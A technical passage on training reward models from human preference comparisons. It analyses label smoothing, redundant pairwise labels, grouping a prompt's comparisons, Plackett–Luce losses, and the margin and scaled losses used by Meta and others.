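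The method depends on stopping training at the right time. Zhu and colleagues prove that the scores and labels both stop changing only when the score gap is 0 and the labels are one half, so training forever would erase everything the model had learned. With β = 0.7, the original label's weight is 30% after one epoch, 9% after two and under 3% after three. Later epochs therefore mostly train the model to match its own recent predictions, which helps explain why the model doesn't overfit.

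The main experiment with language models used comparisons from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, relabeled by a reward model of 6 billion parameters whose scores served as the truth. The reward models trained on these labels had 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Standard training began to overfit after one or two epochs, while the held-out loss with smoothing kept falling until it leveled off. A policy trained on the standard reward model got worse by the true scores after a few thousand steps, while one trained on the smoothed model kept improving. In a second experiment, on summaries of Reddit posts, standard training lost much less accuracy on the test data, but the policies still differed clearly.

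These experiments repeated whole datasets, so they show the effect of repeated epochs but can't separate the effects of repeated prompts, responses and implied labels. The theory also doesn't fit the shuffled rankings well, because Zhu and colleagues assume that every comparison is an independent random draw, in which the weaker option sometimes wins. The comparisons from one labeler's ranking all follow the same order. In a ranking of nine, the top response therefore wins all eight of its comparisons, and its best-fitting score is still infinite, even though eight comparisons should cover it better than one.

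### Dropping the implied comparisons

The most direct evidence on implied labels comes from Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They asked scientists to each rate five hypotheses that AI had generated from their own recent papers. The scientists scored each hypothesis from 1 to 9 on qualities including novelty, feasibility and the probability of being true. The researchers then turned these ratings into comparisons and trained reward models to predict them.

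Five hypotheses, h1 to h5, give ten pairs. When the training data included pairs whose labels could be inferred from others, training accuracy reached almost 90%, but test accuracy stayed below 60%. The researchers then kept only the four consecutive pairs: h1–h2, h2–h3, h3–h4 and h4–h5. Qwen3-14B, the best of the base models compared on the reduced data, settled at a test accuracy of about 61%, close to its training accuracy.

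Bao and colleagues attribute the overfitting to the inferable pairs. The 30-point difference between training and test accuracy is strong evidence of memorization. For comparison, they found that independent reviewers of conference papers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time. But dropping six of the ten pairs did more than remove implied labels. Each hypothesis had been in four comparisons, and now the two at the ends of the ranking were in one and the three in the middle were in two. The prompt, which included the scientist's own ideas, appeared four times instead of ten, and an epoch had 60% fewer comparisons. Any of these changes could have reduced overfitting, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of transitivity.

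The improvement on new data may also have been small. Test accuracy rose from below 60% to about 61%, and most of the visible change was that the model fit its training data less closely.

Dropping pairs can also discard information. If the five hypotheses are listed from best to worst, the consecutive pairs imply all the others. But the main model learned novelty, feasibility and probability from the same pairs, and a scientist may rank the hypotheses differently on each. If h2 is less novel than both h1 and h3, for example, the labels for h1–h2 and h2–h3 don't show which of h1 and h3 is more novel, but the dropped h1–h3 label would have. Four labels carry at most 4 bits, while a full ranking of five hypotheses carries up to 6.9.

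Even when the order is right, training on only the four consecutive pairs separates the middle three scores more slowly than training on all ten pairs. Under Zhu and colleagues' rule for the first training step, all ten pairs would move the five scores in the proportions 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The four consecutive pairs would move them in the proportions 1, 0, 0, 0 and −1, because each of the middle three responses has one win and one loss. Later steps do spread the middle scores apart. The other six pairs follow logically from the consecutive four, but they still help training place the responses.

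An experiment to isolate the effect of the implied labels would have to hold constant the prompt, the number of comparisons and how often each response is used. Six responses are enough. One dataset could compare every pair within A, B and C and every pair within D, E and F. The other could compare the six in a ring: A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E, E–F and F–A. Both have six comparisons and use every response twice. Within a group of three, the last label follows from the other two a third of the time, while in the ring it follows from the other five only once in 360 cases. If the model overfitted much more on the groups of three than on the ring, the implied labels would be the likely cause.

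## What does training on all of a prompt's comparisons together change?

When all the comparisons among a prompt's K responses form one batch element, the reward model updates on each response once per epoch instead of K−1 times, and training takes much less compute. Ouyang and colleagues report that this stopped the overfitting they had seen with shuffled comparisons. But their recipe also changed how much each prompt counts and probably how many updates an epoch contains, so grouping the comparisons may only partly explain the improvement.

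### The InstructGPT recipe

Each batch holds 64 prompts, and each prompt comes with all of its four to nine ranked responses. One update has four steps:

1. The reward model reads every response once, together with its prompt, and gives it a score.
2. Every pair that the labeler ranked contributes a Bradley–Terry loss, computed from the two scores. Tied pairs contribute nothing.
3. Each prompt's loss is the average over its pairs, and the batch's loss is the average over its prompts.
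4. The optimizer changes the parameters once.

For a prompt with K responses and no ties, the loss is

loss = 1 / (K(K−1)/2) · Σ −log sigmoid(r_i − r_j)

where the sum runs over every pair in which response i ranks above response j.

If each of the 64 prompts has nine responses, the batch contains 64 × 36 = 2,304 comparisons but only 576 responses. Processing the comparisons separately would require processing 4,608 responses, two for each comparison. Training on them together reduces this number by a factor of K−1, where K is the number of responses per prompt. The factor is eight for nine responses and three for four. The reduction applies to both the forward pass, which computes the scores, and the backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change. Each comparison involving a response contributes a gradient for that response's score. These gradients are added into one number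 before the backward pass through the network begins, so the network needs only one backward pass per response.

Training on all of a prompt's comparisons together takes more memory, because the prompt's responses must all be in the same batch. Ouyang and colleagues limited prompts and responses to about 1,000 tokens each, so nine responses, each paired with its own copy of the prompt, can take up about 18,000 tokens.

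### One ranking of four responses

Suppose a labeler ranks four responses A, B, C and D from best to worst, and the reward model starts by giving them equal scores. Each of the six comparisons pushes its winner's score up by 0.5 and its loser's score down by 0.5. A wins three comparisons, so its pushes add up to 1.5, and dividing by six gives 0.25. The same sum for any response and any scores simplifies to

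push = (actual wins − predicted wins) / number of pairs

where the predicted wins are the sum of the response's probabilities of beating each rival.

| Response | Actual wins | Predicted wins | Push on its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.5 | +0.25 |
| B | 2 | 1.5 | +0.083 |
| C | 1 | 1.5 | −0.083 |
| D | 0 | 1.5 | −0.25 |

The pushes shrink as the model learns the order. Once the four scores are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, the model predicts 2.57 wins for A, and the push on A's score falls to 0.07.

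Shuffling the comparisons produces almost the same total change in the scores. If training could change the four scores directly, and each comparison moved them by a tenth of its push, adding up all six comparisons before moving anything would take the scores to 0.150, 0.050, −0.050 and −0.150. Applying the comparisons one at a time, starting with A–B and ending with C–D, would take them to 0.146, 0.049, −0.049 and −0.146. The results differ slightly because each later comparison starts from scores that the earlier ones have changed.

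So shuffling the comparisons would hardly matter if the scores were stored in a table. But a reward model computes its scores from text, and each update changes how the network responds to that text, so shuffling lets the network memorize which responses have already won. Grouping combines all of A's results into one update, computed before the network has changed.

Grouping also lets opposite results cancel. In a ranking of nine, the fifth response wins four comparisons and loses four. If all the scores start equal, its total push is zero, so its text has no effect on the first grouped update. Shuffled training would update on that text eight times, four times upward and four times downward, and these updates cancel exactly only if the network responds to the text in the same way each time. Across all nine responses, cancellation reduces the total size of the pushes from 36 to 20. With four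 responses, it reduces the total by a third.

### Weights, updates and batch size

Ouyang and colleagues say that the grouped model "achieves much improved validation accuracy and log loss". They give no figures showing which part of the recipe was responsible, and at least two changes besides grouping could have contributed.

One change is how much weight each prompt gets. Shuffling all the comparisons together counts each one equally, so a prompt with nine responses (36 pairs) has six times as much influence as a prompt with four (6 pairs). Averaging the loss over each prompt's pairs gives both prompts the same influence. If long rankings caused most of the overfitting, reducing their weight would reduce overfitting even without grouping comparisons by prompt.

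Weighting rankings by the amount of evidence in them would give a ranking of nine responses about three times the weight of a ranking of four, which lies between the recipe's equal weights and the factor of six from shuffling. To estimate the evidence, suppose the nine responses are equally good, so that every order is equally likely. Each response then has anywhere from zero to eight wins with equal probability. The variance of that number is 6.7, compared with 2 for the number of heads in eight independent coin flips. The 36 labels from the ranking are therefore 3.3 times as noisy as 36 independent ones, and they determine the scores about as precisely as 11 independent comparisons. By the same calculation, the six labels from a ranking of four are equivalent to 3.6 independent comparisons.

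Training on all of a prompt's comparisons together also changes the number of updates. The table assumes roughly 33,000 prompts with nine responses each. The first two rows show hypothetical runs, because Ouyang and colleagues don't report the batch size of their shuffled run.

| Training run | Comparisons per batch | Updates per epoch | Updates that include a given response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, small batches | 64 | 18,700 | 8 |
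| Shuffled, large batches | 2,304 | 520 | usually 8 |
| Grouped by prompt | 2,304 | 520 | 1 |

Making fewer updates could by itself limit overfitting. Ouyang and colleagues used Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so the size of each step depends mainly on the learning rate. Averaging the loss over 36 comparisons therefore doesn't make the step 36 times smaller. At the same learning rate, 18,700 small-batch updates could move the parameters much further than 520 large-batch ones, and each small-batch update would follow a noisier gradient.

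Comparing the two lower rows would isolate the effect of grouping. Both runs use the same comparisons, batch size and number of updates, and they weight the comparisons equally because every prompt has nine responses. If repeated updates on the same response cause the overfitting, the run with large shuffled batches should overfit and the grouped run shouldn't. If the number of updates causes it, neither run should overfit. InstructGPT's results are compatible with either explanation.

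### Grouped batches in later work

Kaufmann and colleagues compared random batches with grouped ones to check that grouping did no harm, because their ResponseRank method needs certain comparisons to be in the same batch. They trained ordinary Bradley–Terry models on the MultiPref dataset with both kinds of batches. Grouped batches raised accuracy on held-out MultiPref comparisons by 0.9 points, which is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). On RewardBench 2 the gain was 0.4 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.536).

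Kaufmann and colleagues grouped comparisons from across the dataset that differed in how strongly the annotators agreed, with an average of 4.58 comparisons per group. Because the groups didn't come from shared prompts, they removed little or no repetition of responses, so the result doesn't test the InstructGPT recipe. It does suggest that merely changing which comparisons share a batch can shift accuracy by almost a point. A gain of that size from grouping by prompt therefore wouldn't prove that repeated responses had been the problem.

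Repeating the data had a larger effect in the same experiments. The Bradley–Terry models' accuracy on held-out MultiPref comparisons fell from 74.2% after two epochs to 70.9% after three, but their RewardBench 2 scores rose from 51.1% to 52.6%.

*CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) adapts the InstructGPT recipe more directly. It introduces a dataset for training Chinese reward models, with about 28,000 prompts and slightly more than five responses per prompt. All of a prompt's responses go into the current batch if they fit, and any that don't fit go into later batches. No response appears in two batches, which the researchers expect to reduce overfitting, but comparisons between responses in different batches are lost. For example, if a batch has room for only three of five responses, those three provide three comparisons and the remaining two provide one, so six of the ten possible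 comparisons are lost.

Wen and colleagues also add the average squared score to the loss, which keeps scores close to zero. With the formula as published, the loss for a single pair with a single label is lowest at a score gap of about 0.67, whereas the plain loss keeps falling as the gap grows. This penalty is a second safeguard against overfitting, and it works even where no responses repeat. Their finished model ordered 86% of comparisons correctly on open-source prompts and 83% on prompts from real users, while the best of the existing models they tested reached about 75% on each. Their main ablations varied how they built the dataset but not the batching, so they don't show how much grouping contributed. Filtering the labels made by GPT-4o with a reward model trained on human judgments raised accuracy on open-source prompts from 78% to 84%, so the data did matter.

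Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) goes a step further and puts the prompt and two or three responses in a single row of text. In the InstructGPT recipe, the reward model processes each response once but processes the prompt again with every response. With a 1,000-token prompt and three 300-token responses, separate rows contain 3,900 tokens in total, while a shared row contains 1,900.

Meta calls the shared row an approximation to scoring responses in separate rows, probably because a language model processes text from left to right, so a later response's score can depend on the responses before it. When the trained reward model scores a single response, only the prompt comes before it. Meta shuffled the responses, which at least stops the model from learning that the best one always comes first. Meta reports that the shared row made training more efficient without reducing accuracy.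 There was also little repetition to remove, since each prompt had only two or three responses and each response appeared in at most two comparisons.

Other developers have continued to count batches in pairs. The 13-billion-parameter reward model in *UltraFeedback* (2023) trained for one epoch on batches of 512 pairs, which the paper counts as 1,024 responses, two separate ones for each pair. If the pairs had come from groups of four responses, with all six pairs in each group included, 512 pairs would have involved only about 340 responses.

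### Modeling the whole ranking

Averaging over pairs still treats a ranking as a set of separate comparisons. The Plackett–Luce model, named after the statistician Robin Plackett and the psychologist Duncan Luce, gives a probability to the ranking as a whole. It describes a labeler who picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on. With p = e^r as the strength of each response, the probability of ranking four responses in the order A, B, C, D is

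P = p_A / (p_A + p_B + p_C + p_D) · p_B / (p_B + p_C + p_D) · p_C / (p_C + p_D)

The loss is minus the logarithm of this probability. With two responses, only one factor remains, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. A Plackett–Luce loss also requires grouping, since it can't be computed without all the scores.

If four responses have equal scores, Plackett–Luce gives each of the 24 possible orders a probability of 1/24, so its loss is ln 24, or 3.18. The six pairwise losses add up to ln 64, or 4.16, because adding them assumes that the six labels are independent, whereas Plackett–Luce accounts for the redundancy among them.

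The two losses also push the scores differently. Before any averaging, the pairwise pushes on A, B, C and D are +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, while the Plackett–Luce pushes are +0.75, +0.42, −0.08 and −1.08. Under Plackett–Luce, the last-ranked response, D, gets the largest push because the labeler passes over it in all three choices, whereas the first-ranked response, A, takes part in only one.

With enough data, both losses lead to the same scores if the Plackett–Luce model is correct. Under that model, the order of any two responses follows the Bradley–Terry formula whatever else is in the ranking. Kaufmann and colleagues, citing earlier statistical work, also say that fitting Bradley–Terry to all the pairs in a ranking estimates the same parameters as fitting the full ranking.

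In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023), Zhu, Jordan and Jiao prove an error bound for the full Plackett–Luce estimate and another for the estimate from separate pairs, which they identify as InstructGPT's method. The bound for the full ranking is close to the best possible when the number of responses per prompt is small. The bound for separate pairs gives a theoretical justification for splitting a ranking into pairs, even though the pairs aren't independent.

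The full Plackett–Luce model should use the data somewhat better, because in large samples no other standard estimate is more precise than maximum likelihood under the correct model. The advantage is small when the responses are equally good. By the earlier measure, a ranking of four is equivalent to 3.8 independent comparisons under Plackett–Luce and 3.6 under the pairwise loss, and a ranking of nine is equivalent to 12.3 and 10.8. These figures measure how precisely the scores can be estimated in theory, so they don't show which loss would make a large neural network memorize less.

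The extra precision also depends on assumptions about people that may be wrong. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) proves that longer rankings can reduce the number of queries an algorithm needs, but also gives a reason to doubt this result. The proof assumes that a labeler shown several copies of the same two items judges each copy independently. A real person who judges A better than B will probably say so for every copy, so the repeated answers add little new information.

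### Why training on four responses reversed the scores

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports a failure using one prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", and answers sampled from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The GPT-3.5 answers were mostly short, while the GPT-4 answers added details. GPT-4 also acted as the annotators. The researchers asked it to choose as someone who wanted a concise answer in 30% of cases and as someone who wanted to learn more in 70%.

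The researchers trained one reward model on each of two datasets, both with 800 questions. In the first, each question had one response from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4. In the second, each had one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. The labels recorded only the annotator's favorite response, which came from GPT-4 about 70% of the time in both datasets. On 1,000 new pairs, each with one response from each model, the reward model trained on two responses per question was right about 70% of the time. The one trained on four was right less than half the time because it tended to score the GPT-3.5 responses higher.

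The loss for four responses was the first factor of Plackett–Luce, which models the choice of a favorite. This factor assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), meaning that the odds between two options stay the same when other options are added. Near-duplicates break that assumption. Three similar GPT-4 answers split the 70% of annotators who like detail, so each wins about 23% of the time, while the single GPT-3.5 answer wins 30%. A reward model trained with this loss can match these shares only by giving the GPT-3.5 answer the highest score.

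Xu and colleagues also prove a general result for a simplified case. Responses come in two kinds, and each person likes one kind and doesn't care which response of that kind they get. Let ζ be the probability that the language model produces the more popular kind. With K responses to choose from, where K is at least three, training favors the less popular kind whenever the share of people who like the popular kind is below

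F = (ζ − ζ^K) / (1 − ζ^K − (1 − ζ)^K)

If the language model produces the popular kind of response 80% of the time and people choose among four responses, F is 0.66, so a 60% majority would lose. With two responses, F is always one half, so the majority wins. The failure can get worse as the language model improves, because a better model produces more of the popular responses, which splits the majority's vote further.

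Xu and colleagues suggest turning each choice into several pairwise choices as a possible fix, though they warn that this may have its own flaws. The table applies different losses to their example, assuming that annotators who like detail are indifferent among the three GPT-4 answers. The correct score gap is 0.85 in favor of GPT-4, which corresponds to 70% of annotators preferring GPT-4.

| Label | Loss | Score gap in favor of GPT-4 | Predicted share preferring GPT-4 |
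|---|---|---|---|
| Favorite of four | First factor of Plackett–Luce | −0.25 | 44% |
| Favorite of four | Three pairs, favorite against each other response | −0.25 | 44% |
| Full ranking | Plackett–Luce | 1.37 | 80% |
| Full ranking | All six pairs | 0.85 | 70% |

Splitting the choice of a favorite into pairs doesn't help here, because choosing the GPT-3.5 answer produces three wins over GPT-4 answers, while choosing a GPT-4 answer produces only one win over the GPT-3.5 answer. A full ranking fixes this, because an annotator who likes detail places all three GPT-4 answers above the short GPT-3.5 answer. With full rankings, Plackett–Luce gets the order right but exaggerates the gap, while the InstructGPT recipe recovers the correct share.

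The experiment therefore isn't evidence against training on all of a prompt's comparisons together. It used one prompt and simulated annotators, although Xu and colleagues say other prompts gave similar results. It suggests that developers should collect full rankings if they show people more than two responses, and that the pairwise loss is safer than Plackett–Luce when some responses are near-duplicates. The pairwise loss is also easier to use with incomplete rankings like those in the CHEEMS data, because developers can leave out any pair without a clear winner.

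### When grouping adds nothing

With two responses per prompt, there is only one comparison, its weight is 1, and each response appears once, so the InstructGPT recipe is identical to ordinary training. Many preference datasets have this form, and a reward model that overfits on them needs a different remedy. If a prompt has several pairs with no responses in common, grouping them puts the prompt's text into one update but doesn't reduce how many times the model processes the responses.

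Grouping also removes repetition only within an epoch, so it doesn't prevent the overfitting that comes from training for several epochs.

Grouping also gives the reward model no information about preference strength beyond what the ranking implies. If a labeler ranks four responses A, B, C, D from best to worst, the loss is the same whether B is nearly as good as A or nearly as bad as D.

Ouyang and colleagues collected some of the missing information, but their reward model's loss did not use it. Before ranking the responses, labelers rated each one's overall quality from 1 to 7, and the instructions encouraged ties between responses of similar quality.

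## How does a margin in the loss work, and what did it gain?

A margin is an amount that the loss subtracts from the score gap, so a reward model has to score the two responses further apart before the loss becomes small. Meta introduced one with Llama 2 in 2023 and made it larger for pairs where annotators saw a clearer difference. Accuracy rose by 1.3 to 1.6 points on the clearest pairs but by only about half a point overall, and that overall gain could be chance. Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 in 2024, and it is optional in the training libraries that support it today.

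### The margin loss

Unlike OpenAI, Meta put its annotators' ratings into the loss. For *Llama 2*, annotators wrote a prompt, saw responses from two versions of the model and had to choose one. They then rated the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better, and the last option also covered cases where they were unsure. The loss for each pair is

loss = −log sigmoid(r_preferred − r_rejected − m)

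where the margin m depends only on the rating. Meta tried two sets of margins.

| Rating | Small margins | Large margins |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a reward model scores the preferred response 2 points above the rejected one. Without a margin, the loss is 0.13 and the push toward a larger gap is 0.12. Subtracting a margin of 3 from the gap gives −1, which raises the loss to 1.31 and the push to 0.73. For any gap g and margin m, the push is sigmoid(m − g).

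| Score gap | Push with no margin | Push with m = 1 | Push with m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |

A margin changes little when the model has a pair badly wrong, because the push is already close to its maximum of 1. When the model already separates a pair well, the margin multiplies the push by about e^m, which is 2.7 for a margin of 1 and 20 for a margin of 3. Much of the extra training effort therefore goes to clear pairs that the model already orders correctly. (A scaled loss, by contrast, multiplies the push by the same factor at every gap.)

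When the gap equals the margin, the loss is 0.693 and the push is 0.5, the same as for the plain loss at a gap of 0. The push weakens gradually as the gap grows but never stops, so with a single label the gap can grow well past the margin. With a hinge loss, the kind used in support vector machines, the push would stop as soon as the gap reached the margin.

Margins also make some labeling errors more harmful. Suppose an annotator mistakenly picks the worse response and rates it significantly better. Once the model scores that response 2 points higher, the plain loss pushes the scores apart only weakly, but a loss with a margin of 3 still pushes them apart with a gradient of magnitude 0.73.

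### What happens to the ideal gap

If 90% of judges prefer response A to response B, the plain loss is lowest at a gap of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. Now suppose every judge gives the same rating, so the margin is m whichever response wins. The best gap is the one where the two groups' pushes cancel:

0.9 · sigmoid(m − g) = 0.1 · sigmoid(m + g)

With m = 1, the solution is about 3.10. The table gives the best gap for other shares and margins.

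| Judges who prefer A | No margin | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.73 | 2.32 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.10 | 5.08 |

With a margin in the loss, the score gap no longer equals the log-odds that a judge prefers A. Read as log-odds, a gap of 3.10 would mean that 96% of judges prefer A, when the true share is 90%. With a margin of 3, a 60% majority gets a gap of 2.32, which would mean 91% without a margin. For large margins and a majority share p, the best gap is close to m + ln((2p − 1)/(1 − p)), where m is the margin, so raising the margin by 1 raises the gap by about 1.

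The margin widens the score gaps because it leaves some probability unassigned. If two responses have equal scores and m = 1, the formula gives each a 27% chance of winning. Statisticians use the same formula for contests that can end in a tie, where the remaining 46% is the probability of a tie. Meta's annotators had to pick a winner, so no label in the data corresponds to that 46%. The model can reduce the unassigned probability only by moving the scores further apart.

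With a margin, the score gap can reflect how strongly people prefer a response. Suppose half of the judges find A significantly better and the other half find B slightly better. The plain loss is lowest when A and B have the same score. With Meta's large margins, the judgments for A get a margin of 3 and those for B get a margin of 1, so the loss is lowest when A is 1 point ahead.

Margins can also give different gaps to pairs on which judges agree equally often. If 99% of judges prefer the same response, the best gap under the plain loss is always 4.60. With the large margins, it is 5.59 if they all call the winner slightly better and 7.58 if they all call it significantly better. The gap then combines how many judges prefer a response with how strongly they prefer it, so a developer can't tell from the gap alone how much each contributes.

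### The Llama 2 ablation

Meta trained its helpfulness reward model with no margin, with small margins and with large margins, then measured accuracy on held-out comparisons from its own annotators.

| Rating of the test pair | No margin | Small margins | Large margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
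| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The average gain is small compared with other differences in the same paper. Meta's final helpfulness model reached 63.2% on this test set, while GPT-4, which was not trained on Meta's comparisons, reached 58.6%.

Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each of 14 weekly batches, so the test set had at most about 14,000. At that size, the standard error of an accuracy near 62.5% is 0.4 points. The standard error of the difference between two models is usually smaller, because both are tested on the same comparisons and only those that exactly one model gets right affect the difference. If those make up 10% of the test set, the standard error of the difference is 0.27 points, and if they make up 20%, it is 0.38. The 0.5-point gain from small margins is then 1.3 to 1.9 standard errors, which chance could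 plausibly produce. The 0.1-point difference between small and large margins is too small to distinguish from chance.

The gain on significantly better pairs is more convincing. Without a margin, accuracy averaged 62.5% and was at least 54.5% at every rating level, so at most about a third of the test pairs can have had the top rating. If a fifth did, there were about 2,800 such pairs. Assuming again that the models differ on 10% of pairs, the standard error is 0.6 points, so the gains of 1.3 and 1.6 points are 2.2 and 2.7 standard errors. These estimates leave out variation between training runs, which could be just as large, and Meta reports only one result for each setting.

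Meta also concluded that the larger margin hurts accuracy on similar pairs, but the evidence for this is weak. On the closest pairs, the model with large margins was 0.2 points below the model with none and 0.7 points below the one with small margins. If there were 5,000 such pairs, the standard error would be about 0.45 points. Both sets of margins give these pairs a margin of 0, so larger margins could only hurt accuracy on them indirectly, by changing what the model learned from the other pairs.

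Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it isn't obvious why a margin would improve it. A margin may help by changing which pairs most influence the model's shared parameters. When the score gap is 0, a margin of 3 raises a clear pair's push from 0.5 to 0.95 and leaves a near-tie's push at 0.5. If the features that decide clear pairs conflict with those that decide near-ties, the model will tend to learn the ones that decide clear pairs. That would explain why the gain was largest on clear pairs. Meta considers accuracy on those pairs the most important for improving its chat model, and its annotators agreed with each other more often on them.

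The average gain is probably larger on the test set than it would be on the training mix. As Llama 2's responses improved, annotators found it harder to choose between them, and the share of near-ties rose sharply from batch to batch. The batches also grew, from about 5,600 comparisons in the first to 249,000 in the last, and the last four supplied 55% of the total. Meta held out the same number of comparisons from each batch, so the early batches, which have a higher proportion of clear pairs, make up a larger share of the test set than of the training data.

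### Two peaks in the scores

Meta also plotted the scores that each version of the reward model gave to the test responses. With a margin, the scores became more extreme and split into a high group and a low group. The split was stronger with large margins. Meta warns that reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to this kind of change, and suggests more work on calibrating rewards.

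Such a shift is unsurprising given the size of the margins. Suppose the model gives every significantly better pair the same score gap and orders 79.1% of the pairs correctly. The plain loss is lowest at a gap of 1.33, which corresponds to 79% confidence. With a margin of 1, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.08, or 89% confidence, and with a margin of 3, at 4.02, or 98%. The model's accuracy on these pairs rose by less than 2 points, so most of the added confidence would be unjustified.

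The two peaks could appear even if the model doesn't sort responses into good and bad. Meta usually reports scores after a sigmoid, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the histogram uses that scale, spreading out the raw scores can be enough to produce two peaks. A bell curve of raw scores centered on 0 becomes two peaks after a sigmoid once its standard deviation exceeds about 1.4. Before PPO, Meta reverses the sigmoid and standardizes the scores, which would undo a uniform stretch but not a change in the shape of the distribution.

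Another, more favorable plot from Meta compares the average scores from its helpfulness and safety reward models with human ratings. Three annotators rated the quality of each response from 1 to 7. Meta describes the models' scores as well calibrated overall and concludes that they can measure the quality of a single response, even though the models were trained only on pairwise comparisons.

Meta trained these models with the margin, so the plot isn't evidence that the plain loss would do as well. It also doesn't show whether the margin helped, since there is no matching plot for a model trained without one. "Well calibrated" has a weaker meaning here than in the earlier discussion of log-odds, because average scores can rise with quality ratings even if every score gap overstates how often people would choose the better response.

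### Why Llama 3 dropped the margin

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes using Llama 2's training objective without the margin, which Meta removed because of "diminishing improvements after data scaling". Meta gives no figures and doesn't explain why more data made the margin less useful. The explanations below are inferences from other details in the two papers.

The most likely explanation is that Meta filtered the data. Llama 3's annotators still rated each preference on four levels, but Meta trained only on pairs with the top two ratings, significantly better and better. The margins for those two levels are 1 and 2/3 in the small set, or 3 and 2 in the large one. When every remaining pair has a similar margin, the margin mostly widens all the score gaps and does little to distinguish clearer pairs from less clear ones. The ratings still affected Llama 3's reward model, since they determined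 which pairs it learned from.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) sets the margin for each pair using an estimate of preference strength. On the pairs with the strongest preferences, the margin alone brought only minor improvements, which the paper attributes to differences that were already large. Adding a margin to all the data did improve the reward model. These results offer some support for the idea that margins help more when a dataset mixes clear and close pairs, although the margins came from estimates and not from annotators' ratings.

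More data could also make the margin redundant, because the model may learn from people's choices, without the ratings, how far apart two responses are. This is the most direct reading of Meta's wording, but nobody outside Meta can check it without results from several dataset sizes.

Near-ties are a less convincing explanation. They do help explain why the average gain was small for Llama 2, since a near-tie has a margin of 0, which leaves its loss unchanged. If their share had kept growing, the margin would have affected less and less of the data. But Llama 3's filter removed the near-ties, so they could have influenced the decision only if Meta tested the margin before filtering.

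Meta also used the reward model differently for Llama 3. For the final version of Llama 2, it had combined rejection sampling with PPO, which depends on the size of the scores. For Llama 3, it used the reward model mainly to pick the best of 10 to 30 responses to a prompt, then trained the policy with DPO, which doesn't need a reward model. Picking the best response depends only on the order of the scores, so Meta had less to gain from better gaps. It also selected high-quality training examples by keeping those with scores in the top quarter, which depends on the order of scores across different prompts.

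### Margins in 2025 and 2026

Recent work generally treats the loss without a margin as the norm. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) presents it as part of the standard recipe for reward models, and *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default objective. The standard formula and sample code in Lambert's textbook also have no margin. This evidence is incomplete because, as Lambert points out, the developers of the most complex models haven't published full details of their training.

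Researchers still use Llama 2's margin loss as a baseline for new methods. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) compares its approach with a version of that loss that takes the margin from the difference between two reward scores in the dataset instead of a four-level rating. NVIDIA had preference ratings for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) but chose a scaled loss because earlier work had found that it beat both the plain loss and the margin loss.

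Other researchers have replaced fixed margins with ones that change during training. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) sets the margin for one pair from the model's current gap on another pair with a weaker preference. In the DPO version, these margins have no upper limit, and the loss can fluctuate rapidly or even explode unless the margins change slowly. A fixed margin of 1 or 3 can't grow during training, but a developer has to choose it before knowing how large the model's gaps will be.

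*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses the name "Bradley-Terry loss with margin" for a scaled loss, which multiplies the loss by 1, 3 or 10 and subtracts nothing from the gap. A reader comparing results for "the margin loss" therefore has to check which formula each paper uses.

Training libraries mostly let the developer choose whether to use a margin. TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models on feedback, applies one only if the dataset has a column for it. The *Paper Index* in TRL's documentation shows how to fill that column with Meta's small margins. OpenRLHF, another open-source library, uses the plain loss by default. Its *Supervised & Preference Training (SFT / RM / DPO)* lists a setting that turns on a separate margin for each pair, which also requires a margin field in the data.

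NVIDIA's NeMo RL library is more restrictive. *Reward Model Training in NeMo RL* describes only Bradley–Terry reward models and a data format that ranks two responses but has no field for preference strength. The library supports the HelpSteer3 data by default, so a developer who follows the guide trains on which response was preferred, without the strength ratings that NVIDIA used in its own scaled loss.

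Some methods that train policies directly on comparisons also use a fixed margin. SimPO, a relative of DPO, scores a response by its average log probability per token, multiplied by a constant β, and subtracts the same margin from every pair's gap. Hugging Face gives settings from the SimPO paper with β = 2.5 and a margin of 1.375. With these settings, the push falls to one half when the preferred response's average log probability is 0.55 higher than the rejected one's, which makes its tokens about 1.7 times as probable on average. The margin encourages a wider separation between responses, but it adds no information about preference strength because it is the same for every pair.

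## How else can a loss use annotators' ratings of preference strength?

A developer can also use the ratings to weight the loss (a scaled loss), replace the certain label with a probability (a soft label), or train the model to predict the rating itself (a threshold model). In published comparisons, each has done better than the margin in some settings and worse in others. The choice of loss affects the size of the score gaps more clearly than it affects how often the reward model picks the better response.

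### The scaled loss

The scaled loss is the Bradley–Terry loss times a weight w that grows with the rating:

loss = −w · log sigmoid(r_preferred − r_rejected)

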